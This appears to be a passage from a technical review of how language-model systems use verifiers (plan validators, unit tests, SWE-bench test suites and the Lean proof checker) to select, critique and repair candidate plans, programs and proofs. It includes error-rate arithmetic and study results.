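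The critiques themselves are a likely cause. Stechly and colleagues' 2024 preprint includes a full colouring run in which the first attempt had three real clashes. GPT-4's critique found one, missed two, and added a clash between two points that no line connects, so the next attempt had to satisfy an invented rule as well as the real ones. In the Blocksworld test set, 40 of GPT-4's plans contained an impossible action. As critic, GPT-4 called 25 of them invalid, but it never correctly identified the first impossible action and the precondition that failed.

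The critic can also accept a faulty plan for no good reason. In another run, it rejected a faulty plan because it wrongly placed the blue block on the yellow one instead of the red one. Two attempts later, it accepted a plan that left two of the three goals unmet. If the first guess is right 40% of the time, the Blocksworld error rates imply that about a quarter of the plans accepted in the first round would be wrong.

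Asking the critic to reason step by step helped most in Game of 24, where false rejections fell to 4.3% and the score rose from 3% to 32%, close to the 38% that GPT-4 reached with a sound verifier. The critic wrote 17 times as much text to do this. On colouring, it still rejected 60% of correct answers, and the loop solved none of the 100 problems.

### Verdicts and explanations

Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from having enough guesses and a sound verifier. The clearest support is a comparison of two ways to choose among 15 guesses. Picking the most common answer kept scores close to those for a single guess. Having a verifier choose raised them from 5% to 28% in Game of 24, from 16% to 40% in colouring and from 40% to 68% in Blocksworld. The rise in renamed Blocksworld, from 4% to 9%, is too small to be strong evidence with only 100 problems.

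They also conclude that detailed critique adds little. That fits the results for Game of 24, colouring and renamed Blocksworld, where scores for different levels of feedback differ by only a few points. In those three domains, 25 fresh guesses did at least as well as any form of feedback. Fresh guesses also take less compute per attempt, because the prompt doesn't grow with each failure.

The Blocksworld results contradict the second conclusion. Naming the first error raised GPT-4's score from 60% to 87%, well above the 72% it reached with 25 fresh guesses. In the renamed version, which has the same logic, VAL's messages gave the same kind of information but did not help. How much an explanation helps seems to depend on whether the generator is good enough at the task to use it. Designers should therefore measure this benefit for each task, including tasks such as writing proofs, where error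 messages look quite different.

### Better results from self-criticism

Other early results were also discouraging. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that GPT-4 and Llama 2 did worse on school mathematics and common-sense questions after reviewing their own answers. Reviewing sometimes turned correct answers into wrong ones, though stronger models tended to lose less accuracy.

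*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, reports much better results. The researchers used models from October 2024 and gave the generator worked examples of plans. The same model then judged each plan, for up to ten rounds, with no feedback from VAL. VAL scored the final plans and, in comparison runs, replaced the critic. For some Blocksworld runs, the critic's prompt also contained eight worked critiques, and the researchers made sure their verdicts agreed with a plan validator.

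| Gemini 1.5 Pro (% solved) | No critique | Self-critique | VAL as critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2 | 79.5 | 92.7 |
| Logistics | 60.7 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
| Renamed Blocksworld | 22.3 | 37.8 | 37.3 |

The self-critique scores in the first and last rows use a majority vote of five critiques. In the smaller Blocksworld, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also improved, from 68% to 89.5%, but the much smaller Gemma 2 did not.

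Much of the gain comes from the critic's instructions, which are to take each action in turn, look up its preconditions, check them, and write down the resulting situation. This is essentially VAL's procedure carried out in text. On validation problems with three to seven blocks, this prompt raised accuracy from 56% without self-critique to 80%. Without the domain model and the numbered instructions, accuracy reached only 64%. When the researchers also dropped the request to verify each action, accuracy was about 57%.

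Bohnet and colleagues' critic rarely rejected a correct plan, unlike GPT-4 in graph colouring and renamed Blocksworld. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) reports a consistent result for very small models trained on tasks such as multiplication and Sudoku. Self-checking improved their accuracy if they seldom rejected correct steps.

So self-criticism can work when the rules are explicit and the model applies them one by one. A written mathematical proof has no such list of preconditions, so this success is weak evidence about how well models check proofs. Even in planning, systems with similar scores can differ in reliability. A failed run with VAL as the judge ends without an accepted plan, but a model that judges its own plans may return a wrong one as correct, and false acceptance was its most frequent error.

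### Stronger planners

Newer models have overturned the claim that language models cannot plan. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026) tested language models on 45 newly generated tasks in each of eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. Some of the Blocksworld tasks have hundreds of blocks. Each language model received the domain model, the task, two examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes, but no tools or feedback. VAL checked the plans, and the researchers discarded any that failed.

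| System | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

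Gemini 3.1 Pro's results varied by domain. It solved all 45 tasks in Spanner, where the best classical planner solved 38, but only 16 in Rovers, where LAMA solved 34. Replacing the ordinary names with random ones no longer makes performance collapse. Gemini's reasoning showed that it recognised four of the eight domains from their structure alone, so it may have drawn on similar problems in its training data. But in the four it didn't recognise, it solved only seven fewer tasks than with the ordinary names.

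Given these results, the generator can no longer be assumed to be weak, but its plans still need validation. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced no valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks, and without a check a user could not tell which of its plans to trust. Checking remains easy even for very long plans, such as one with 1,729 steps that GPT-5 found. Where classical planners apply, they still need less computing power, since they often finish within seconds on one processor core, while the language models need large clusters of graphics processors.

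A model that plans well might also be a good critic, but Corrêa and colleagues didn't test that. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence from open models with up to 27 billion parameters. It compares direct answers with answers after step-by-step reasoning on eight kinds of planning question. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the skills needed to simulate a plan, such as deciding whether an action is possible, working out its effects and validating a complete plan. They helped little with questions about which situations are reachable, or which facts every successful plan must make true along the way. A critic that follows a plan step by step should therefore improve as models do. A critic's claim that no plan exists deserves more suspicion, as GPT-4's false claim of impossibility showed.

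In another of their tests, the models did poorly even at simple verdicts, correctly judging whether candidate answers were valid only 50% of the time on average. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activations was right 66% of the time, so the models held some information about validity that their verdicts did not reflect. Where a domain model exists, running VAL avoids this problem and takes very little compute.

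## Code sampled until it passes the tests

Most software has no equivalent of the domain model that VAL uses to check plans, so programmers usually check it with unit tests, which run part of a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Tests are an unsound verifier because a wrong program can pass if it fails only on inputs they don't include. How much this harms repeated sampling depends on how often the generator is right and how often its wrong programs pass.

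### Ten thousand attempts per problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested how much repeated sampling helps a weak model. They drew up to 10,000 independent answers per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, coverage for Google's small Gemma-2B model rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, where the task is to write a patch (a change to existing code) that resolves a real GitHub issue, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time resolved 43%.

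Coverage c often followed the curve c ≈ exp(ak^b), where k is the number of samples and a and b are fitted constants. On many tasks, each tenfold increase in samples added a similar number of solved problems. This slow rise suggests that the problems differ widely in difficulty. None of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problems, even with 10,000 samples. These models are older and probably saw less code in training.

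Sampling could also save money. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek's model resolved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o resolved 24% for $39.

A correct sample is useful only if the system can pick it out. On competition mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then chose one answer per problem by majority vote, by the score of a reward model (a model trained to rate answers), or by a combination of the two. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from solving 40.5% of the problems to 41.4%. With 10,000 samples, the system returned a wrong answer to more than half of the problems even though a correct one was among the samples.

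For code, Brown and colleagues used the benchmark's own tests to select among the sampled patches. A developer working on an open issue would not have many of those tests, because the project's maintainers wrote them together with the real fix. The same tests also determined whether a patch counted as correct, so the 56% includes any wrong patches that passed them. On 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the same patch could pass the tests on one run and fail on another. Two of these problems involve Python sets, which have no fixed order, so a patch that doesn't sort the items passes only on some runs. Sampling 250 attempts gives such patches many chances to pass by luck.

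### The arithmetic of an imperfect verifier

Suppose each candidate is right with probability p, right candidates always pass, and wrong ones pass with probability f. One draw can then end in three ways. The system accepts a right candidate with probability p, accepts a wrong one with probability (1 − p)f, or rejects the candidate and draws again. A rejection puts the system back where it started, so it doesn't affect the ratio between the two kinds of acceptance. The first accepted candidate is therefore right with probability

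p / (p + (1 − p)f).

The number of draws does not appear in this formula. Drawing more candidates makes the system more likely to accept one, but does not make the accepted candidate more likely to be right.

| Right candidates (p) | Wrong candidates that pass (f) | Accepted candidate is right | Average draws until acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 69% | 7 |
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 17 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 91% | 91 |

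In the second row, the tests catch 95% of wrong candidates, but wrong candidates outnumber right ones by 99 to 1, so about five wrong candidates pass for every right one.

False acceptances also end the search early. If each draw has a 1% chance of being correct (p = 1%) and the limit is 100 draws, a system with a perfect verifier returns a correct program in 63% of runs and nothing in the rest. If the verifier accepts 5% of incorrect programs (f = 5%), the system returns a program in 99.8% of runs, but a correct one in only 17%.

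Now let the verifier also refuse right candidates, with probability r. The chance that the first accepted candidate is right becomes

p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f).

If f is zero, false rejection only adds draws. Otherwise it also lowers accuracy, because each rejection of a correct candidate leads to another draw, which may produce a wrong candidate that passes. In the first row of the table, rejecting half of the correct candidates lowers the accuracy from 69% to 53% and raises the average number of draws from 7 to about 11. A pass multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by (1 − r)/f, so doubling the false acceptance rate lowers accuracy as much as halving the share of correct candidates that pass.

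Some test suites often reject correct solutions. When Brown and colleagues tested the solutions that CodeContests lists as correct, at least one failed on 35 of 122 problems. Some of these problems allow several correct outputs, but the tests accept only one.

### Weak models and weak tests

The value of f depends on the kinds of mistakes the generator makes as well as on the tests, although the formula treats it as a property of the tests alone. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examined whether weaker models make more of the mistakes that tests miss. The verifier was the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises. HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to the same exercises, provided the ground truth. A program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones counted as a false acceptance.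 Most models produced 200 programs per HumanEval exercise and 50 per MBPP exercise.

One HumanEval exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list. A program by the model CodeGen picked them out but turned each into a whole number, so 2.5 would become 2. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the program passed. In another exercise, Code Llama's program sorted a list of number words but dropped the duplicates.

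Models that were right less often on a single attempt had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests. The relationship was nearly linear across several model families. For many of the weaker models, programs that passed were right less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so no amount of sampling against those tests could bring these models up to GPT-4o's accuracy. The correlation came mostly from exercises with poor tests, and it was stronger when Stroebl and colleagues analyzed only those exercises.

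Stroebl and colleagues also asked when to stop sampling. A correct program earned 1 point, accepting a wrong one lost between 0 and 8 points, and returning nothing scored 0. Computing time carried no penalty. When a wrong program lost 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, and at high enough penalties it was best not to try at all. More attempts can hurt because the exercises differ in difficulty. Models solve the easy ones within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard exercises, where a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong. The best limit was often below ten, but for the Code Llama and Command families it was much higher when the penalty was small, because false acceptances rose more slowly with the number of attempts. The researchers could not explain this difference between families.

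### What better tests would change

Stroebl and colleagues describe resampling with imperfect verifiers as fundamentally limited. Their own theoretical model shows how far that limit depends on the tests. It divides exercises into easy ones (58%) and hard ones (42%). With values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a draw is right 87% of the time on an easy exercise and 13% on a hard one, and 25% of wrong programs pass. One unchecked draw per exercise would be right 56% of the time. Keeping everything else fixed and lowering f gives:

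| Wrong programs that pass | Accuracy with unlimited draws | Best limit if an error costs 1 | Best limit if an error costs 4 | Best limit if an error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 72% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5% | 89% | none | 2 | 1 |
| 1% | 97% | none | none | none |

Better tests raise the accuracy that sampling can reach and remove the reason to stop early. Another sample is worthwhile as long as p/(1 − p) is greater than f times the penalty for an error, where p is the chance that a sample is correct and f is the chance that an incorrect one passes the tests. With a penalty of 4, hard exercises with p = 13% meet this condition when f is below about 3.7%.

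A single figure for all hard exercises makes this result look better than it is, since some are much harder than others. On a problem with p = 0.1%, an extra draw at the same cost is worthwhile only if fewer than one wrong program in 4,000 passes. Few test suites are likely to be that strict, although a sound proof checker is, because its f is zero. Stroebl and colleagues' result is therefore best read as a limit on tests. Weak models can still gain a great deal from sampling if the verifier is good enough, and writing more tests may be a better use of effort than drawing more programs.

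### Audits of SWE-bench

Later studies measured how many wrong patches for real software pass the tests. Each SWE-bench task pairs an issue with the tests that maintainers added or changed when they fixed it. Maintainers write these tests to confirm their own fix, not to catch every other way of getting it wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from which human reviewers tried to remove unfair tests.

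Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined accepted patches from three coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the maintainers' patch changed. When the researchers ran each project's whole test suite, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed. They then had a language model write tests that pass with the maintainers' patch and fail with the agent's, or the reverse. In these tests, 29.6% of accepted patches behaved differently from the maintainers'. Because a difference isn't always an error, the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. They estimated that 11% of all accepted patches were wrong, which inflated the agents' scores by about six percentage points.

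One issue concerned SymPy, a mathematics library that wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user switched off automatic evaluation. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. This removed the false error, but it also made SymPy accept points that really did have imaginary coordinates.

*UTBoost* (2025) added generated tests and corrected the program that reads the test results. These changes exposed 169 wrongly accepted patches on SWE-bench Verified and 176 on SWE-bench Lite. They altered 24% of the positions on the Verified leaderboard and 41% on the Lite leaderboard.

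*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found far more with a more aggressive method. It had GPT-5 write new tests from the issue, the maintainers' patch and the existing tests, then loosen any that required details specific to that patch. A program then traced which lines of code the patch could affect, and GPT-5 wrote tests for the lines that no test had yet run. Finally, GPT-5 wrote plausible but wrong patches that still passed, and the system added a test to catch each one. Three language models voted on whether a patch was really wrong, and if a correct alternative patch failed a test, the system loosened that test.

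One task involved passing a database password to another program that accepts only text. The maintainers' patch converts the password to text first. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. They failed a test with a numeric password.

The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that 30 leading agents had got past the original tests. The average score fell by 14.6 points, and the top agent fell from first place to fifth as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. The first round of new tests exposed at least one wrong patch on 190 tasks. Testing the remaining lines raised the number of tasks to 198, and the attacks raised it to 251. A test can run a faulty line and still miss the fault if it doesn't check what the line produces.

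Stricter tests can also reject correct code. Yu and colleagues found over-strict new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks and corrected them by hand. Excluding those tasks lowers the count to 1,683 rejected patches, or 15%, and the average fall in score to 11.2 points. This more conservative figure is still well above the earlier estimates.

The top agent's scores also give a rough value for f. If the stronger tests are right, 189 of the agent's 500 patches were wrong, and the original tests accepted 83 of them. That makes f about 44%, although this average mixes tasks that have good tests with tasks that have almost none. An agent that resampled until the original tests passed would mostly add false acceptances on tasks it could not do.

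Harder tasks do not necessarily have better tests. SWE-Bench Pro has longer tasks in several programming languages, and the best agent in the study passed only 45.9% of them. Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 of its tasks that at least one agent had passed. The new tests exposed a wrong patch on 97 of these tasks, and scores fell by 16.5 points on average.

### Tests that reject correct patches

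SWE-bench also has the opposite fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of about 82 tasks (59.4%). Because OpenAI selected the tasks for their difficulty, this percentage doesn't apply to all of SWE-bench Verified, but the 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16% of that benchmark.

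In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. A correct patch that uses another name fails. For such a task r is close to 1, so extra sampling helps mainly by giving the model more chances to guess the name. A model can also pass by remembering the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. On one of them, its reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the issue did not, along with the software version that introduced it.

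OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken, mostly because of over-strict tests, missing requirements, misleading descriptions or tests that check too little. Reviewers disagreed most about tests that check too little. Human engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while AI agents under human supervision chose it in 4.1%. Both figures are far below the 97 in 150 that Yu and colleagues found, but OpenAI looked for tasks too flawed to use, whereas Yu and colleagues counted any task where a new test rejected at least one accepted patch. Reading a test suite may also reveal fewer gaps than running wrong patches against it.

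### When repair damages correct work

As with GPT-4's self-criticism, refinement can turn a correct candidate into a wrong one after a false rejection. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, propose a stopping rule called VRR-Stop for loops in which both the checking and the repairing are unreliable. It uses four error rates:

- ρ₀, the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong candidate
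- ρ₁, the chance that it rejects a right one
- α, the chance that a repair makes a wrong candidate right
- β, the chance that a repair makes a right candidate wrong

Let b be the probability that the current candidate is right. If a repair fixes a wrong candidate with probability α and breaks a right one with probability β, one more repair changes b by an expected (1 − b)α − bβ. This change is zero when b = α/(α + β). VRR-Stop repairs the candidate if b is below that threshold and returns it otherwise. The threshold does not depend on the verifier's error rates, but the system needs them to estimate b.

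Wu and colleagues tested the rule on school mathematics problems with the small model Qwen2.5-3B. The same model served as the verifier and voted eight times on each answer. In a deliberately harsh setting, the repairing model received a corrupted copy of the problem while the verifier received the original. Repair corrected a fraction α = 0.320 of the wrong answers and broke a fraction β = 0.786 of the right ones, so the boundary was 0.320/1.106, or 28.9%. Repairing every answer once reduced the share of right answers from 70% to 0.70 × 0.214 + 0.30 × 0.320, or 24.6%.

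VRR-Stop uses the votes to choose which answers to repair. With ρ₀ = 0.364 and ρ₁ = 0.177, an answer that gets five of eight votes has about a 75% chance of being right, and VRR-Stop returns it. An answer with four votes has a 27% chance, just below the boundary for repair, so VRR-Stop sends it to be repaired. When the repairing model received the correct problem, α was 0.423 and β was 0.020, which put the boundary at 95%. An answer with a 75% chance of being right is then worth repairing, so no single confidence threshold works for both settings.

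In one of the harsh runs, the model correctly calculated a payment of $75 for a task billed every 10 minutes, but only four of the eight votes accepted it. The repairing model was given a corrupted copy of the task that said every 17 minutes. Its answer of $40 was wrong, but six votes accepted it. By the calculation above, VRR-Stop would have ordered this repair too, since it can use only average rates and the votes.

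If a verifier is better than chance and its error rates stay fixed, it accepts more answers across a whole set of problems when more of them are right. Acceptance can therefore rise while correctness falls only if those error rates change, for instance because repairs produce more convincing mistakes. The repair rates appear to have changed. At the first-round values of α and β, the share of right answers should have settled near 29%, but it was 11.6% after five rounds. Wu and colleagues treat constant rates as an approximation over a few rounds.

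VRR-Stop got 72.2% of answers right with an average of 0.72 repairs, compared with 11.6% for repairing every answer five times. The paper emphasises this gain of 60.6 points, but repairing every answer five times was bound to do badly in this setting. Making no repairs scored 70.0%, and VRR-Stop's 2.2-point lead over that could be chance. With the correct problem, five repairs raised the score from 74.0% to 87.5%, and VRR-Stop gave up some of that gain, reaching 84.5%.

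VRR-Stop still needs a verifier whose votes help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Wu and colleagues measure this by 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁, which is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. For Llama-3-8B, the value was 0.03. VRR-Stop estimated the error rates incorrectly and finished with 22.3% of answers right, compared with 80.3% without any repairs. A simpler fallback, VRR-Guard, keeps the best candidate so far and replaces it only if a new one gets at least five more of the eight votes. It scored 79.3% with the same model. In the setting where repair helped, the five-vote requirement limited VRR-Guard to 81.0%.

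## A proof-writing agent taken apart

Unlike a test suite, a sound proof checker never accepts a wrong proof of the statement it is given, so an agent can make hundreds of attempts at a proof without increasing the risk of a false acceptance. Its designers can therefore focus on using those attempts well. Several groups have added or removed parts of such agents to see how much feedback, memory and search tools contribute.

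### Lean, its kernel and "sorry"

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and their proofs as code. A short example is

`theorem double (n : Nat) : n + n = 2 * n := by omega`

The part before `:=` is the statement that n + n equals 2n for every natural number n. The proof comes after `by` and consists of tactics, which are commands that each carry out part of an argument. One tactic is enough here because `omega` can do simple arithmetic with whole numbers. In longer proofs, Lean keeps a list of goals, which are the claims still to prove. Each tactic closes a goal or replaces it with others, and the proof is complete when no goals remain.

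Tactics are complicated programs that may have bugs, so each one has to produce a detailed proof in Lean's basic logic. A small program called the kernel then checks every step. We have to trust the kernel, but not the tactics or the language model that chose them. This matters for proofs too long for anyone to read closely. The agents in *LeanMarathon* (2026) turned seven theorems about Erdős problems from two research papers into Lean proofs totaling about 27,000 lines.

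The placeholder `sorry` closes any goal without proving it, and the file still compiles. This lets a mathematician or a model write an outline, confirm that the main result follows from it, and fill the gaps later. An agent's final check has to look for `sorry`, because a proof that contains it is incomplete.

### The loop in AxProverBase

In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) built AxProverBase to find out which parts of a proof-writing agent matter. The loop is close to AxDafny's, with Lean in place of Dafny. In the full version, a memory model keeps notes on failed attempts, as in AxDafny. The proposer may also make one round of searches before each attempt, on the web or in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

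If a proof compiles but contains `sorry`, the system extracts the goal at each gap and reports it. It also rejects new axioms and tactics that only suggest a next step. As in AxDafny, a second language model then reviews the proof. Here it also checks that the theorem's statement is unchanged. This reviewer may mistakenly reject a correct proof that Lean has accepted, but it cannot approve one that Lean has rejected.

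In one of the paper's examples, the agent needed two attempts. The theorem is about a ring, a system with addition and multiplication in which ab need not equal ba. The agent had to show that if ab = −ba, then (a + b)² and (a − b)² both equal a² + b². In its first proof, it correctly set out to show that ab + ba = 0, then called `ring_nf`, a tactic that normally expands such expressions. Lean reported that the tactic had made no progress in one place and that ab + ba did not occur in either remaining goal.

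The memory model inferred that this family of tactics had failed because it assumes that ab = ba, an explanation missing from Lean's messages. It recorded this, along with the laws needed to expand the squares by hand. The second proof applied those laws one at a time, and both Lean and the reviewer accepted it. The library searches returned mostly unrelated theorems about power series and polynomials.

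### What each part contributes

Requena and colleagues built the system up part by part and tested each version on 100 random problems from PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from an undergraduate mathematics competition. The generator was Claude Opus 4.5, with 10,000 tokens (word fragments) for reasoning. The versions with feedback had up to 100 attempts per problem.

| Version | What the next attempt can use | Result |
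|---|---|---|
| Single shots | Nothing | About 5% solved with 20 samples |
| Refinement | The last attempt and its errors | The largest gain from any part |
| History | The last five attempts and their errors | A further clear gain |
| Notes | The last attempt and a page of lessons | On average 7% more theorems than the history, at 20% lower total cost |
| Notes and search | The same, plus library and web searches | The best result, by a smaller margin |

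The notes cost 10% less than the history for an equal number of attempts. The rest of the 20% saving presumably comes from finishing proofs sooner.

In most of Stechly and colleagues' planning tests, fresh guesses worked as well as detailed feedback. Unlike those tasks, proofs let a model work in stages. If an attempt leaves three gaps, Lean returns the exact goal at each one, and the next attempt can fill two of them and keep the rest of the proof. A fresh guess has to get everything right at once, which almost never happens for hard theorems.

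It is less certain that notes work better than history than that having some memory helps. The researchers ran each of these versions only twice, and the 7% gain is at most seven of the 100 theorems. They also report that results with notes varied half as much between runs, but two runs are too few to measure variation well.

Sorting the failed attempts by the first error Lean reported helps explain the gains. Between plain refinement and the full system, attempts that used a nonexistent name fell by 53% and syntax errors fell by 26%, while the number of attempts that failed because of unsolved goals hardly changed. The full system therefore spent a larger share of its attempts on the mathematics.

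The choice of model mattered much more inside the loop than in independent sampling. Each of the four models solved about 5% of the problems with 20 independent samples, but inside the loop the Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as the Gemini 3 models. Gemini 3 Flash tried to load nonexistent library files in 56% of its failed attempts, compared with 33% for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. Designers should therefore compare generators inside the loop, because scores on independent samples may not reflect how well a model uses feedback.

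With 32,000 reasoning tokens and 50 attempts, AxProverBase solved 54.7% of the full PutnamBench. Across all the benchmarks in the study, the average cost per problem was $12.60, including failures. Hilbert, a more elaborate system that breaks theorems into subgoals, solved 55.9%, but its limit was 1,880 million tokens per problem, compared with 4.2 million for AxProverBase.

These scores are now far behind the best. *Eureka* (2026), a public proving service that uses an open-weight DeepSeek model, has proved 670 of the 672 PutnamBench problems, which leaves almost no room for improvement on the benchmark. The ablations still show how the parts compare when the generator can't easily solve the problems.

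### Why notes can beat a transcript

If the model learns on its second attempt that a tactic fails in non-commutative rings, a transcript of the last five attempts will no longer include that lesson by the eighth, and the model may make the same mistake again. Notes can keep the lesson for as long as it is useful. They are also shorter, so each call costs less and the model has less irrelevant text to read.

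Notes can also generalise. Lean's error shows that one tactic failed on one line, while the note in the ring example rules out a whole family of tactics for the rest of the proof. However, the memory model may generalise wrongly. It is instructed to record facts and leave strategy to the proposer, but its notes in the ring example also included a section on the correct approach. Although that advice happened to be right, bad advice in notes can mislead every later attempt.

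### When a poor first draft stalls

AxProverBase starts from a single draft. *Prover Agent* (Baba, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that this works badly with much smaller models. In its system, an 8-billion-parameter model writes a proof in ordinary language, and a similarly sized model trained for Lean turns it into code. The system makes up to 50 drafts. If none passes, it picks the one with the fewest Lean errors and tries up to 50 times to repair it. If that also fails, it proposes three lemmas (smaller results that may help), tries to prove them, and uses the ones it has proved in another attempt at the theorem.

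The main test was MiniF2F, a set of 244 school and olympiad problems.

| Stage | Total attempts allowed | Solved with DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Solved with Goedel-Prover-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 1 | 61.5% | 64.3% |
| More drafts | 50 | 79.9% | 84.4% |
| Repairs | 100 | 82.0% | 85.7% |
| Lemmas and final proof | 260 | 82.8% | 86.5% |

Fifty repairs solved five more problems with one prover and three more with the other, and the lemma stage added two with each. These gains are small, but they came after plain sampling had nearly stopped helping. In a separate comparison, the success rate of sampling without repairs levelled off at about 80 attempts, and adding repairs raised it further.

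Repairs did this only when the system had enough drafts to choose from. Starting from one draft or from the best of ten, even 100 repairs left the success rate well below that of plain sampling. Starting from the best of 50 worked, and starting from the best of 100 gave almost the same result. Repairs mostly addressed errors in the existing code, so a bad strategy in the draft tended to remain.

Lemmas help by reducing how much the model has to get right at once. Suppose a proof has six independent steps and the model gets each one right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds with probability 1/64, so a proof takes 64 attempts on average. If the proof is split into three lemmas of two steps each, each lemma takes four attempts on average, for a total of 12, plus the attempts needed to assemble the proof. Baba and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The saving depends on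 the checker, because a lemma that Lean has accepted needs no further attempts.

Some of the system's lemmas are special cases that never appear in the final proof. In one problem, the system tried n = 3, and the model then quickly settled on induction. Without the lemmas, the model switched between approaches, reached induction late and failed to work out the details.

### Dividing a budget between drafts and repairs

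A simple model shows why one draft may not be enough. Let g be the probability that a fresh draft is repairable, meaning that its strategy can work, and let r be the probability that one repair completes such a draft. With a budget of B attempts, the system makes n drafts and spends the rest on repairing the most promising one. If it always recognises a repairable draft, it succeeds with probability

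(1 − (1 − g)^n) × (1 − (1 − r)^(B − n)).

The first factor is the chance of having a repairable draft, and the second is the chance of completing it. With n = 1, the result can never exceed g, however many repairs follow. The formula leaves out drafts that pass immediately, so it applies to problems too hard for that. For B = 100, it gives:

| Repairable drafts (g) | Success per repair (r) | Best split | Success with best split | Success with one draft and 99 repairs |
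|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 10 drafts, 90 repairs | 99% | 50% |
| 5% | 5% | 50 drafts, 50 repairs | 85% | 5% |
| 2% | 20% | 83 drafts, 17 repairs | 79% | 2% |

The rule is to spend more of the budget on whichever step is less likely to succeed. A designer rarely knows g and r but can run a trial on sample problems instead. The designer keeps drawing drafts until new ones stop solving problems or lowering the smallest error count, then repairs the best draft. When repairs stop making progress, the designer returns to fresh drafts. If a repair costs more than a draft, the designer compares progress per dollar.

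This rule should carry over to programs and plans if the system can recognise a promising draft and its verifier is close to sound and complete. The number of errors is only a rough guide to a draft's promise, since one remaining error can contain the whole difficulty of the problem. With a weaker verifier, the system may stop at a wrong draft or damage a right one, so it needs a stopping rule such as VRR-Stop.

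The third condition is that repairs stay close to the original draft. A strong general model can instead discard a failed strategy and start again with its notes, which makes the repair more like a well-informed fresh draft. That makes g effectively close to 1, which may be why one draft was enough for Claude Opus 4.5. The two studies used different models and problems, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation.

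### Training the generator on accepted proofs

The loop can also improve the generator itself, because every accepted proof is a correct example to learn from. AlphaProof, which Hubert and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2025, used this method. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaProof's network first learned to predict the next tactic from the current goals by imitating human proofs in Mathlib. Another model then translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof searched for proofs of these, and training raised the probability of the moves that led to accepted proofs.

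The search builds a tree in which each branch is a possible tactic. When a tactic splits a goal into several, AlphaProof must prove all of them. It starts with the one that looks hardest, so that it doesn't waste effort on the others if that one can't be proved. For an especially hard problem, AlphaProof can generate many variants and train on them before returning to the original. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a geometry system, together reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

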